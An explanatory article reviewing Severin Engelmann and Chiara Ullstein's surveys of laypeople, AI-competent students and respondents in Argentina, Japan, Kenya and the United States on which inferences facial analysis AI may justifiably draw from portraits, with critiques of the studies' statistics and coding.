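# Severin Engelmann and Chiara Ullstein's cross-national studies of attitudes toward facial analysis AI

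## Facial analysis AI and the first survey of laypeople

Facial analysis AI is software that infers attributes such as age, emotion or intelligence from a picture of a person's face. It differs from facial recognition, which identifies a person or verifies an identity. Companies use facial analysis AI to choose advertisements, assess job applicants on video and detect drivers' moods. Between 2022 and 2024, Severin Engelmann, Chiara Ullstein and colleagues published three surveys on which conclusions software can justifiably draw about people from their portraits. They first surveyed laypeople, recruited without regard to their knowledge of AI, then people who know the field, and finally 4,468 people in Argentina, Japan, Kenya and the United States.

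### How developers build facial analysis AI

A company or research group first decides which attributes the software should report about a face, such as gender, anger or trustworthiness. Annotators then label a large number of pictures with these attributes. Developers train a model on the labeled pictures, using a program that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output for each picture is close to the label. For a new face, the model outputs the label that its training has tied to similar faces.

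Annotators have little say over the labels. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) is based on several weeks of fieldwork at annotation companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia and 24 interviews. Clients turned their own needs into instructions, and annotators applied the resulting categories, mostly treating them as a technical matter.

The ChaLearn First Impressions dataset, a large public collection for training software to judge personality, illustrates the process. It holds 10,000 YouTube clips, each about 15 seconds long, of people talking to a camera. Online workers compared the clips in pairs and chose which person looked, for instance, friendlier or better organized, and which one they would rather invite to an interview. The dataset's creators converted about 345,000 of these comparisons into scores between 0 and 1, which developers train their models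 to predict. Jacques Junior, Palmero and colleagues (2020) examined the original comparisons in *Person Perception Biases Exposed* and found that workers more often judged women than men to be open to experience, and older men than younger men to be conscientious. The conversion into scores enlarged the gender differences. A model trained on these scores learns to predict the workers' impressions, which may have little to do with what the people in the clips are like.

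Labels can also come from the people in the pictures. *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (Kosinski, 2021) used the profile photos of 1,085,795 people who had stated their political orientation. An existing facial recognition network converted each face into a list of 2,048 numbers, and a statistical model learned which patterns of numbers went with "liberal" or "conservative". Given one liberal's face and one conservative's face from an American dating website, the model correctly identified which was which in 72% of pairs. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and human judges are right about 55% of the time.

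### The dispute over reading character from faces

Developers often appeal to the way people perceive each other. *First Impressions* (2018), a review of software that predicts "apparent personality" (personality as strangers perceive it), cites research in which people formed impressions from a tenth-of-a-second glimpse, but acknowledges that support for the validity of these impressions is inconclusive. Kosinski argues more boldly that people may miss or misread cues that an algorithm can find, so their poor accuracy does not limit what software could achieve.

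Critics see facial analysis AI as a return of physiognomy, the practice of reading character from looks. Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Physiognomy Revisited*, recount that the nineteenth-century criminologist Cesare Lombroso held that physical traits revealed who was a criminal, and that Nazi institutions measured skulls and noses to sort people by race. Stark and Hutson (2022), in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, call many current products "the automation of the caliper" and urge American lawmakers to abolish them. The psychologists Keles, Lin and Adolphs (2021), in *A Cautionary Note on Predicting Social Judgments from Faces*, warn that most social judgments from faces are either invalid or of unknown validity.

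Much of the disagreement is about what a successful prediction proves. An accurate model trained on strangers' impressions has only learned to imitate those impressions. When the labels come from what people report about themselves, accuracy shows that the model has found some difference between the photos, but the difference may lie in pose, expression or grooming. Kosinski accepts that such changeable features could fully explain the political result. *When AI Looks Into Your Face, It Spits Out Dangerous Nonsense*, from the McGill Office for Science and Society, describes a small test in which the writer gave a character-reading app two selfies with the same clothes, background and lighting. The app's assessment of his temperament changed because he had smiled in one of them.

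Researchers still try to infer traits from faces. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) scored photos of about 96,000 MBA graduates on the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In an earlier validation sample, the method's scores had correlations of 0.14 to 0.36 with people's own questionnaire answers, so they captured at most about 13% of the variation in those answers. Estimated starting pay was nevertheless 8.4% higher for men and 11.8% higher for women in the top fifth of "desirable" photo personalities than in the bottom fifth. With controls for race, attractiveness, business school and other factors, the gaps shrank to 4.3% and 4.7%. The pay figures are estimates from a data company's model, which weakens the result somewhat. Niessner (2025), a member of the team, states in a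 slide presentation that the researchers do not advocate using the method to screen job applicants.

Some vendors already restrict what their models will infer. Datta and colleagues asked image models from Google and OpenAI whether the people in 150 AI-generated portraits were gay or straight, and both models consistently refused to answer, but they often complied with requests to make a face look gay or straight. When Engelmann and Ullstein began their work, much less was known about what the public would permit. They knew of many studies on how people form first impressions, but of none on whether people think it is acceptable for software to form them.

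### The survey method

Engelmann and Ullstein share first authorship of the 2022 study. They carried it out in Jens Grossklags's research group at the Technical University of Munich, with Orestis Papakyriakopoulos, then at Princeton. The study is also part of Engelmann's 2023 dissertation, *Understanding the Legitimacy of Digital Socio-Technical Classification Systems*, which is about what could make it legitimate for digital systems to sort people into categories.

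All three studies share a core design, which the team later adapted for four countries. Each participant reads one of two randomly assigned vignettes, which are short invented scenarios. In the advertising scenario, a company applies AI to social media users' portraits to show them more suitable product advertisements. In the hiring scenario, a company applies AI to application photos and uses the results, along with other measures, to decide whether a candidate suits a job. The team regarded advertising as a low-stakes decision and hiring as a high-stakes one. It specified product advertisements because political ones might have raised the stakes.

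Participants then consider eight inferences the AI might draw: gender, skin color, emotion expression, wearing glasses, intelligence, trustworthiness, assertiveness and likability. Emotion, gender and skin color are common targets of existing software, while the four character traits come from psychological research on first impressions. The team added glasses as an example of an accessory, choosing them over tattoos or piercings because those vary more. Participants rate each inference from 1 (strongly agree that it is justifiable) to 7 (strongly disagree), with 4 as neutral, and then explain each rating in a sentence or two.

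In *What People Think AI Should Infer From Faces*, Engelmann, Ullstein and colleagues (2022) showed participants no portraits. They wanted to know what people think of the inferences in principle, and reasoned that any sample face would create an impression that would probably sway the ratings. The drawback is that participants judged an idea of the software rather than what it infers from an actual face.

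### What laypeople answered in 2022

For the first study, the team recruited US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The platform has a large pool of participants and has supplied much of the labor behind well-known image datasets, so the survey reached a community that does this kind of labeling. The sample is not representative of the American public. The team received 4,752 responses and kept 3,745 after removing people who rushed, failed attention checks or gave every inference the same rating.

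The 2022 study also varied the wording of the question. Each participant judged whether an inference was one of "reasonable", "fair", "justifiable", "acceptable", "responsible" or "appropriate", and half also saw a dictionary definition of their word. Combined with the two scenarios, these variations produced 24 groups of about 155 people each.

Averaged over all eight inferences, the rating was 3.85 in the advertising scenario and 4.41 in the hiring scenario, a difference of half a standard deviation (d = 0.50), which is a small to medium effect. Participants rated the eight inferences very differently, however, so these averages leave out much of the result. The means below come from the *Appendix* to Engelmann, Ullstein and colleagues (2022).

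| Inference | Advertising | Hiring | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing glasses | 2.03 | 3.16 | 0.59 |
| Gender | 2.66 | 3.82 | 0.62 |
| Skin color | 2.88 | 4.19 | 0.61 |
| Emotion expression | 2.97 | 3.62 | 0.36 |
| Assertive | 4.69 | 4.89 | 0.11 |
| Likable | 5.04 | 5.16 | 0.06 |
| Intelligent | 5.25 | 5.34 | 0.05 |
| Trustworthy | 5.29 | 5.18 | 0.06 |

The team used exploratory factor analysis to find inferences that people tended to rate similarly. The analysis produced two groups, here called character traits (intelligent, trustworthy, assertive and likable) and visible features (gender, skin color, wearing glasses and emotion expression). Engelmann and colleagues call these "second-order" and "first-order" inferences, respectively. The two groups were practically uncorrelated, so a participant's view of the character traits barely predicted their view of the visible features.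 The grouping held when the team split the data at random and analyzed each half separately.

Emotion expression is the poorest fit in the "visible features" group, because a face may not reliably show what someone feels. Most participants seemed to believe that it does, but emotion researchers have challenged that belief because expressions vary with context and social setting.

Skin color and likability illustrate the difference between the two groups of inferences. On average, participants accepted the inference of skin color for advertising (2.88) but leaned slightly against it for hiring (4.19). They opposed the inference of likability about as much in advertising (5.04) as in hiring (5.16), and the difference was not statistically significant. Across the whole table, the four visible features account for more than nine tenths of the overall shift between the scenarios.

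Engelmann and colleagues conclude that participants accepted inferences such as gender and skin color in advertising but not in hiring. The mean ratings narrowly support this for skin color. Gender, emotion expression and glasses all drew more opposition in hiring than in advertising, but their means stayed on the agreeing side of the scale's midpoint of 4. The ratings for skin color had a standard deviation of 2.25, higher than the 2.0 that an even spread across the scale would produce, so many people must have held strong views in opposite directions.

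### Two kinds of reason

The written justifications help explain the pattern. The 29,760 answers were too many to sort by hand, so two researchers independently labeled a sample of 1,250. They agreed almost perfectly and settled on seven categories, including one for incomprehensible answers. The team then trained RoBERTa, a language model suited to classifying text, on about 1,000 labeled examples. On 250 further examples, the model chose the right category 95% of the time. It processed at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each answer and assigned a single category, so it will have simplified some longer and mixed justifications.

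Most answers gave one of two kinds of reason, which Engelmann and colleagues call epistemic and pragmatic. Epistemic reasons concern whether a face can show the attribute at all, as in "You can not tell if a person is likable or not in a photo." Pragmatic reasons concern whether the inference is relevant, helpful or harmful for the decision, as in "Color should not matter in job hiring." Complaints that AI inherits human bias could be either kind.

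Participants who rejected inferences about character traits mostly gave evidence-based reasons, with 72% of their justifications in advertising and 75% in hiring stating that AI cannot tell. This would explain why the scenario made so little difference, since a photo that does not show whether someone is likable does not show it in either scenario. Participants rejected inferences about visible features in hiring for other reasons. For skin color, 48% of rejections called the inference irrelevant and 36% called it harmful, while only 5% doubted that AI could make it.

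A minority of participants accepted AI inferences about character traits, and their reasons worried the researchers. In the hiring scenario, participants cited relevance in 55% of the justifications for accepting such an inference, and stated that AI can make it in just 22%. One participant wanted the AI to assess likability because employees have to work in teams, but did not address whether a portrait can show it. Engelmann and colleagues object that the purpose of a decision has no bearing on whether the evidence supports an inference. Engelmann calls such appeals to relevance a "legitimacy pitfall".

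The objection is sound when people treat usefulness as a substitute for evidence, but it would go too far as a general rule. Participants who rejected the use of skin color in hiring rarely disputed that a photo shows it. They thought an employer should not use it. A test of evidence alone would have allowed that inference. A more defensible view is that an inference needs both adequate evidence and an acceptable use.

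### Did the wording matter?

Neither the choice of evaluative word nor the dictionary definition had a significant effect on the ratings of either group of inferences. A preliminary test on both groups together did detect an effect of the word, but it accounted for only about half a percent of the variation and was not significant in the separate tests that followed. Knowledge of AI had a small but significant effect, which the team pursued in its second study.

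Engelmann and colleagues infer that participants have a "robust" concept of which facial inferences are acceptable. They argue that if the judgments had been arbitrary, replacing "fair" with "reasonable" should have changed them. The consistency across wordings is good evidence that the results do not depend on one loaded word, but weaker evidence of firm conviction, because the six words are all favorable and close in meaning. A harder test would be to give people a reason to change their minds, and the researchers propose studying whether the judgments hold up against considerations such as lower costs or claims that the technology is free of bias.

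## AI-competent people compared with laypeople

People who understand AI might be more accepting of its inferences about character than laypeople, if laypeople reject them because they underestimate the software. They might also be more critical, since they know how much depends on the training data. Ullstein, Engelmann and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Competent Individuals and Laypeople Tend to Oppose Facial Analysis AI*, found some support for both expectations in earlier research. In a study by Araujo and colleagues, people with more technical knowledge tended to see automated decisions as fairer. Lee and Baykal found that people with programming knowledge tended to see an algorithm's division of household chores as less fair. The team therefore gave its survey, with the same two scenarios and eight inferences, to people who study AI.

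### Three samples

From late 2021 to early 2022, the team recruited graduate and PhD students focusing on AI at two European universities and a European research institute. Of the 160 respondents, it removed 21 who failed an attention check, seven who had outside help with a knowledge test and ten who scored too low on that test, leaving 122. For comparison, the team randomly selected 122 US laypeople from the Mechanical Turk workers in its earlier data who had rated their own knowledge of AI as "very little" or "novice".

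The two groups differ in more than their knowledge of AI. Of the AI-competent participants, 70% were men and 96% were under 35. Of the US laypeople, 48% were men and 44% were under 35. The laypeople also answered about two years earlier. Any difference between the groups' answers could therefore come from country, age, gender or timing, and these factors could also hide an effect of AI knowledge.

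To check for this, the team surveyed 102 undergraduates in a second-semester lecture at a large European university in June 2022, leaving out those with high AI competence. The undergraduates resembled the AI-competent participants in gender balance, age and country of origin. If AI-competent people differ from both the undergraduates and the US laypeople, knowledge of AI is a plausible explanation. If they differ only from the US laypeople, another factor, such as country or age, is more likely the cause.

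### The knowledge test

The test has nine multiple-choice questions. The team adapted six from a test that other researchers had used in an AI course for 10- to 16-year-olds. In one, participants pick the task that suits machine learning, and the right answer is recognizing spam, not counting key presses or giving a shop's opening hours. The other three questions are based on a deep-learning textbook. In one of these, participants identify the usual loss function (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce) for a model that can assign several labels at once. Every question includes the option "I don't know", so participants don't have to guess.

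The pass mark was six correct answers, so someone could pass on the six easier questions alone. Passing therefore shows a basic understanding of AI, and the participants' degree programs are better evidence of deeper knowledge. Engelmann reports that test scores correlated at 0.57 with the number of technical AI courses a participant had taken, but at only 0.37 with self-rated knowledge. The weaker correlation supports the decision to test people instead of relying on their self-ratings. The US laypeople never took the test, however, so the study sorted its two main groups by different measures.

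### Similar ratings

After correction for multiple tests, the AI-competent participants and the US laypeople did not differ significantly on any inference in either scenario. The table shows their mean ratings, from the appendix to the study in Engelmann's dissertation. Higher numbers mean more opposition.

| Inference | Advertising: AI-competent | Advertising: US laypeople | Hiring: AI-competent | Hiring: US laypeople |
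|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing glasses | 1.67 | 1.57 | 2.53 | 3.31 |
| Gender | 2.92 | 2.43 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| Skin color | 3.22 | 2.65 | 3.98 | 4.10 |
| Emotion expression | 2.75 | 3.13 | 3.35 | 3.85 |
| Assertive | 4.53 | 5.08 | 5.20 | 5.00 |
| Likable | 4.73 | 5.20 | 5.40 | 5.26 |
| Intelligent | 5.60 | 5.58 | 6.09 | 5.61 |
| Trustworthy | 5.88 | 5.68 | 5.93 | 5.20 |

The undergraduates differed significantly from the AI-competent participants only on the item about wearing glasses in the advertising scenario (corrected p = 0.04). In all three samples, the eight inferences again fell into two groups, character traits and visible features, but the grouping was less clear than in the first survey, probably because the samples were small.

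The scenario affected ratings in every sample. Averaged over all eight inferences, AI-competent participants gave 3.90 in advertising and 4.54 in hiring, US laypeople 3.88 and 4.54, and undergraduates 4.06 and 4.71. The effect sizes ranged from 0.62 to 0.71, somewhat larger than in the first survey. When the team analyzed each inference separately for the two main samples, controlling for age, gender, education, country and sample, the scenario significantly affected ratings for the four visible features but for none of the character traits.

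The matching averages may conceal a difference between the groups. US laypeople's ratings of the visible features were about 1.4 points higher in hiring than in advertising, while their ratings of the character traits were nearly the same. AI-competent participants' ratings were 0.8 points higher in hiring for the visible features and about 0.5 points higher for the character traits. Ullstein and colleagues did not test whether the scenario affected the two groups differently, and the samples are so small that the pattern could be due to chance. If it is real, AI-competent people, unlike laypeople, object more to character inferences in hiring, where the stakes are higher.

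### Different reasons

Researchers this time coded all 2,768 justifications by hand rather than with a language model, and could mark several themes in each. One researcher went through 15% of the answers from the two main samples and drew up 57 detailed categories, which the team condensed into 21. Two researchers then independently coded 10% of the answers. Their agreement was above 0.8 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One of them coded the rest. For the undergraduates' answers, three coders reached an alpha of at least 0.7.

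AI-competent participants raised ethical concerns and discrimination more often than either group of laypeople, although only a minority did so. When they discussed visible features, they often acknowledged that the software works while raising these concerns. A typical comment was that detecting skin color "should be trivial for the software" but should not decide who suits a job. Some participants objected that training data for trustworthiness would capture society's stereotypes, not whether people can be trusted. Another treated shared stereotypes as a reason to accept an inference, arguing that software could at least estimate whether someone is likable "on average".

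Both groups of laypeople wrote more about relevance than the AI-competent participants did. In the advertising scenario, 18% of AI-competent participants called gender relevant, compared with 26% of the US laypeople and 29% of the undergraduates. In hiring, relevance made up 15.7% of the themes in the US laypeople's answers about character traits. One of them reasoned that it is "not wise to have a dishonest person around" at work. Engelmann calls this kind of reasoning a "legitimacy pitfall".

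Ullstein and colleagues also found that laypeople more often called a portrait insufficient evidence. For character traits in hiring, this objection made up 56.7% of the themes US laypeople used and 37.5% of the themes AI-competent participants used. The share among undergraduates was 39.3%, almost the same as among AI-competent participants, so knowledge of AI is unlikely to explain the gap. It is also unlikely to explain why AI-competent participants objected more often than US laypeople that likability is subjective, since the undergraduates did too.

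The contrast between ethics and relevance appears in comparisons with both lay samples, but it depends on a fine distinction in the coding. The code book in Engelmann's dissertation lists "It should not matter for the job" as an ethical objection, while a comment that an attribute has nothing to do with the job counts as a remark about irrelevance. Much the same objection could therefore be coded differently depending on its wording. The team also did not test whether the differences in how often these themes appeared were statistically significant, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

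### Do both groups "tend to oppose" facial analysis AI?

The title of the study fits some of its results much better than others. On its scale, scores above the midpoint of 4 indicate disagreement. Both main groups clearly opposed inferences about character traits, with means between 4.53 and 6.09 across the two scenarios, and their overall averages in hiring were also above 4. In advertising, two of the three overall averages were slightly below 4, and the undergraduates' average was practically neutral at 4.06. Both main groups accepted inferences about all four visible features in advertising, and hardly anyone objected to inferences about glasses.

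Even in hiring, the opposition was to inferences about character traits. Seven of the eight means for visible features were below 4, and the exception was US laypeople's 4.10 for skin color. An overall average also depends on which inferences the researchers included. Four of the eight inferences were about character traits, and adding more accessories, such as hats or scarves, would probably have lowered the average. A more accurate title would have said that both groups oppose AI inferences about character.

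Ullstein and colleagues base their wording on the written answers as well as the ratings. In every sample, some participants raised concerns about the inferences, even those that the average participant accepted. This is good evidence against treating any facial inference as common sense, but it does not show that the group as a whole shared those concerns.

### Does knowledge of AI change people's judgments?

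Ullstein and colleagues conclude that differences in AI competence "did not have an effect on the inference ratings". Their data cannot establish this, because a non-significant result can mean either that two groups agree or that the study was too small to detect their disagreement.

By a standard power calculation, which is not part of the study, the smallest difference between the groups that the study could reliably detect is about 0.65 standard deviations, or slightly more than one point on the seven-point scale. The study could easily have missed anything smaller. The calculation assumes 60 people per group in each scenario, a 5% error rate split evenly over eight two-sided tests, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

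For inferences of trustworthiness in hiring, AI-competent participants' ratings averaged 5.93 and US laypeople's 5.20, the largest gap between the two groups on any character trait. The effect size was 0.42, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.79. On its own this result would have been significant (p = 0.02), but the correction for eight tests raised the p-value to 0.18. The correction is sound because each additional test adds a chance of a false positive, but people who know AI may still be noticeably more opposed to this inference. Even for gender in hiring, where both groups averaged 3.93, the interval ran from −0.37 to 0.37.

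Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that groups agree. They decide in advance which differences would be too small to matter, then check whether the data rule out larger ones. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), an experiment with 1,919 participants, includes equivalence tests and a power analysis. The same approach would have suited the comparison between AI-competent people and laypeople, although ruling out small differences would have required far more participants.

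The first survey also provides direct evidence of a small effect of self-reported knowledge of AI. Engelmann and colleagues report a partial eta squared of 0.012 for visible features and 0.022 for character traits, which means that knowledge accounted for roughly 1% and 2% of the variation left unexplained by the other factors in the analysis. Between two groups of equal size, effects this large would mean differences of about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. The second study would have had at most a one-in-seven chance of detecting them. Engelmann and colleagues do not state whether people with more knowledge were more or less accepting.

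The two studies are therefore compatible. Knowledge of AI probably makes little overall difference to how people rate these inferences. Neither study can show that learning about AI changes anyone's mind, because both compare different people at a single point in time. Ullstein and colleagues cite one study, by Pierson, that did follow the same people. Computer science undergraduates in that study became more willing to include gender in a criminal justice algorithm after a single class with much discussion.

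### Students and other experts

Ullstein and colleagues acknowledge that their AI-competent participants were comparatively young and do not represent AI researchers in general. They suggest, for instance, that age may have influenced the participants' criticism of gender categories. The sample also includes no industry developers, although companies decide which facial analysis products reach the market.

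Surveys about AI in general have found much larger gaps between experts and the public. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which Philipp Brauner and colleagues surveyed 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the German public, mostly in early 2023. Participants judged a selection of 71 possible developments, from AI tutors to machines that make life-and-death decisions. On average, the experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public. Expected benefits influenced the experts' overall verdict about three times as strongly as risks did, whereas the public gave risks much more weight.

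These results are compatible with the facial analysis study, because people can be optimistic about AI as a whole without being optimistic about every use of it. The judgments of Brauner's experts varied more across scenarios than the public's did, and some were very negative. A 2024 Pew Research Center survey also supports this explanation. It covered 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts, according to *When experts and the public see AI differently* (Rossi, 2026). eMarketer reports that 69% of the experts but only 21% of the adults expected AI to help the economy, yet 55% of each group worried about AI bias.

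In the Pew Research Center survey, 63% of experts at private companies expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States, compared with 55% of those at colleges and universities. The question was not about faces and the gap is modest, but it suggests that the missing developers might have been somewhat more accepting than the students were.

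## The survey in Argentina, Japan, Kenya and the USA

The first two surveys drew participants from the United States and from European universities, and people elsewhere might judge the same inferences differently. For the third survey, reported in *Attitudes Toward Facial Analysis AI* (2024), Ullstein, Engelmann and colleagues questioned 4,468 laypeople in Argentina, Japan, Kenya and the United States. They chose the countries for their diversity, not to test a theory about national cultures, and avoid cultural explanations for the differences they found.

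### The four samples

Several survey companies could not or would not cover all four countries. The team hired another company that had online panels in each country and collected answers from December 2022 to March 2023, starting with a trial of 50 people per country.

| Country | Participants | Aged 18–34 | Aged 55 or over | University degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 1,123 | 37% | 26% | 52% |
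| Japan | 1,068 | 21% | 45% | 70% |
| Kenya | 1,107 | 52% | 14% | 66% |
| USA | 1,170 | 31% | 36% | 63% |

The samples roughly match each country's adult population in gender and age, but not in other respects. Ullstein, Engelmann and colleagues report in *A Reflection on How Cross-Cultural Perspectives on the Ethics of Facial Analysis* that they recruited only in urban areas with more than half a million inhabitants, to make the countries comparable. All the Kenyan participants answered in English, and two thirds had a university degree, although the team had aimed for half. The Kenyan results therefore describe educated city dwellers better than Kenyans in general.

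### The invented company

Participants read the same advertising or hiring scenario as in the earlier surveys, this time with an invented company called ImageInsight. The team based the list of eight inferences on what the makers of existing software claim it can detect, and replaced "assertive" and "likable" with "age" and "beautiful". This left only two character traits, "intelligent" and "trustworthy", so an average over all eight inferences is not comparable with the averages from the earlier surveys.

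The team also randomly varied what participants learned about ImageInsight, using three "informational settings". Some participants' answers mention claims that the AI is 60% accurate or raises the hiring rate by 20%, so the settings seem to have covered accuracy and business benefits. The 2024 study does not compare the settings, and the team does not seem to have published a comparison elsewhere. None appears on the Technical University of Munich's *The Reasonable Inferences Project* page or in the publication list on its *Chiara Ullstein* page, which runs into 2026.

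The company's claims about its AI may have influenced the ratings. One participant called an inference right because the company said its AI was very accurate. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the claims explain the differences between scenarios or countries, but they may have raised or lowered acceptance everywhere.

### How the team analyzed a written answer

One participant objected that "IQ cannot be seen just through a scan" and added that only tests can measure it. To count such answers, the researchers needed categories that would work in all four countries. Two researchers per country read answers from 50 participants and noted recurring themes. Over six months and four workshops, the country teams agreed on twelve codes, each for one kind of reason, plus one for nonsense answers. An answer can receive several codes, each of which counts as one label.

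Four codes are positive: the portrait shows the attribute, AI can infer it, the inference is relevant, and the participant views AI favorably. Six are negative: the portrait does not show the attribute, AI cannot infer it, the attribute can change or be disguised, the attribute is subjective, the inference is irrelevant, and the inference is harmful. The code for harm also covers general distrust of AI. The two neutral codes are for undecided answers and for remarks about picture quality. The codebook lists the answer about IQ as an example of "cannot be inferred from portrait".

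The two coders for each country separately labeled the same answers and discussed every disagreement until they agreed. They read each participant's eight answers as a set, since one answer can clarify another. For rare codes, they searched the data for further examples.

The team then used DeepL, a translation program, to produce a version of each answer in English, Spanish and Japanese. Direct translations between Spanish and Japanese contained errors in 28% to 30% of the cases checked. Translating through English reduced this to 14%.

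Finally, the team trained three language models, one for each language, on labeled answers from all four countries, so that no country team's coding habits would determine the results for its own country. Each model takes an answer in its own language and estimates the probability that each code applies. The answer receives every code that at least one model rates at 50% or more. The team coded all 35,579 answers this way.

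The final system had an F1 score of 0.71 on labeled answers that the team had set aside for evaluation. F1 combines precision, the share of assigned labels that are correct, with recall, the share of correct labels that the system finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If precision and recall are equal, a score of 0.71 means 29% of the assigned labels are wrong and the system misses 29% of the labels it should assign. An earlier version scored 0.75 but left 6,677 answers without a label. The researchers coded 300 of these by hand and retrained the models, which reduced the unlabeled answers to 1,226 but lowered the score.

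Errors on this scale are unlikely to create a large difference between countries unless the system makes different mistakes in different languages. That possibility is hard to rule out because Ullstein and colleagues do not report separate scores by country or code. They also give no figure for agreement between coders, arguing that discussion until consensus is enough. Discussion can settle disagreements within a country team, but it does not show that the Japanese and Kenyan teams would have labeled the same answer the same way.

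### What participants accepted and rejected

The table shows mean ratings across all four countries, where higher numbers again mean more opposition, and the reasons that participants often gave.

| Inference | Advertising | Hiring | Frequent reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 5.1 | 4.9 | The portrait does not show it; AI cannot infer it |
| Trustworthy | 5.0 | 4.8 | The portrait does not show it; AI cannot infer it |
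| Beautiful | 4.2 | 4.5 | Beauty is subjective |
| Skin color | 3.3 | 4.1 | The portrait shows it; it is irrelevant or discriminatory |
| Emotion expression | 3.3 | 3.7 | The portrait shows it; AI can infer it |
| Wearing glasses | 2.7 | 3.5 | The portrait shows it; AI can infer it |

For age and gender, Ullstein and colleagues give no averages across countries, but they report a wide mix of reasons.

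Participants in all four countries opposed inferences of intelligence and trustworthiness, though their average rating of about 5 corresponds only to "rather disagree". Their two main reasons were that a face does not show these traits and that AI cannot yet judge them. A better system might overcome the second objection but not the first. Across all inferences, reasons about what a portrait can show made up 43% of the labels, and reasons about what AI can do 18%.

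Participants objected least to inferences about glasses. They disagreed about inferences of beauty both within and between countries, and one objected that the result would depend on "the programmers' view of beauty". Skin color divided participants even more. Many agreed that a portrait shows it, but some of them considered it irrelevant to the decision or feared discrimination.

The countries differed more on some reasons than on others. Ullstein and colleagues used the Kruskal-Wallis test to compare how often participants in each country gave a particular reason for a particular inference. A higher H value is stronger evidence that the countries differ. Of the eight combinations tested, the evidence was strongest for the claim that a portrait shows gender (H = 225) and weakest for the claim that beauty is subjective (H = 20). All eight differences were statistically significant, but the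 team cautions that with so many answers, even unimportant differences can be significant.

They also write that negative views were "consistently more prevalent" in hiring than in advertising. But for the two character traits, average opposition was slightly lower in hiring, at 4.8 compared with 5.0 for trustworthiness and 4.9 compared with 5.1 for intelligence. In the first survey, Engelmann and colleagues found a similar but non-significant difference for trustworthiness and a tiny difference in the other direction for intelligence.

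A rough calculation, which is not part of the study, suggests that chance would rarely produce a gap of 0.2 with about 2,200 people in each scenario. But the published averages are rounded, so the true gaps could be as small as 0.1, which chance could explain. If the difference is real, a likely reason is that some participants found these inferences more relevant to hiring than to advertising, since employers want intelligent and trustworthy staff. Higher stakes therefore do not make people more critical of every inference.

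### Differences between countries

Ullstein and colleagues chart each country's average ratings but give full counts for the written reasons. Positive reasons were most common in Kenya and least common in Japan. The second column of figures below leaves out neutral codes and the two negative codes that have no positive counterpart. That column and the one for undecided answers are calculated from the published counts.

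| Country | Positive share of all labels | Positive share of matched codes | Undecided share of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 53.1% | 62% | 1.7% |
| USA | 42.1% | 51% | 5.8% |
| Argentina | 38.0% | 47% | 3.7% |
| Japan | 30.8% | 40% | 9.6% |

These percentages are shares of labels, so the figure for Kenya does not mean that 53.1% of Kenyan participants approved of facial analysis AI. An answer that mentions three reasons counts three times. A negative label also does not always indicate opposition, since someone might accept that AI can estimate age but add that makeup can mislead it.

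The choice of codes also affects the totals, because six codes were negative and only four were positive. Restricting the comparison to matched codes, such as "relevant" and "irrelevant", raises the positive share in every country and gives the USA a slight positive majority. The order of the countries stays the same, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

Age is one possible explanation for the ranking. More than half of the Kenyan participants were under 35, compared with about a fifth of the Japanese. This difference reflects the two countries' populations, so it is not a flaw when describing them, but it makes it harder to tell whether Kenyans are more favorable than Japanese people of the same age. The study includes no comparison that adjusts for age.

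Translation may also affect comparisons between the countries. The English and Japanese questionnaires asked whether an inference was "justifiable", while the Spanish one used "razonable" (reasonable), which the team considered more suitable. Ullstein and colleagues defend this by noting that the choice between such words made no difference in the first survey. But that survey compared English words among Americans, so it cannot establish that a Spanish word and a Japanese one set the same standard.

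People in different countries may also have different habits when answering surveys, such as agreeing with whatever a question proposes or avoiding a firm opinion. Japanese participants' answers were labeled "undecided" almost six times as often as Kenyans', which could reflect a habit of avoiding firm opinions or real uncertainty about the technology.

A general tendency to agree probably does not fully explain the Kenyan results. The objection that a portrait does not show the attribute made up 15.6% of the labels in Kenya and 16.7% in Japan. The two countries differed more on the opposite claim, that a portrait does show it, which made up 24.7% of the labels in Kenya and 13.4% in Japan. Kenyans also cited irrelevance and harm less often than participants in any other country. Argentines wrote the most about usefulness, with the highest shares of both "relevant" and "irrelevant" labels.

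### Differences between scenarios

Participants in all four countries cited irrelevance more often in hiring than in advertising. Its share of the labels was 9.7% in advertising and 15.9% in hiring in Argentina, 7.6% and 14.2% in Japan, 3.6% and 7.5% in Kenya, and 6.9% and 12.2% in the United States. In hiring, participants in every country except Kenya called inferences irrelevant more often than relevant. Complaints about harm and general distrust of AI, which were coded together, were also significantly more common in hiring than in advertising in every country except Kenya.

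The tests behind these results overstate the evidence. They use the t statistic, which is the difference between two groups divided by its standard error (a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance). Values above about 2 or below about −2 count as significant. The team treated each answer as an independent observation, so the Argentine test had 8,769 degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent observations) from only 1,123 people. Eight answers from one person usually provide less information than eight answers from different people, because someone who worries about harm in one answer is likely to do so in others.

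A simple check, not part of the study, is to assume the worst case, that each person's eight answers are identical. The number of independent observations would then be an eighth as large, and each t value would shrink by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The table leaves out the minus signs.

| Country | Irrelevance: reported t | Irrelevance: worst case | Harm: reported t | Harm: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
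| Argentina | 10.00 | 3.54 | 3.25 | 1.15 |
| Japan | 10.61 | 3.75 | 5.17 | 1.83 |
| Kenya | 9.17 | 3.24 | 1.05 | 0.37 |
| USA | 9.75 | 3.45 | 6.39 | 2.26 |

The result for irrelevance remains significant in all four countries. For harm, only the American result does.

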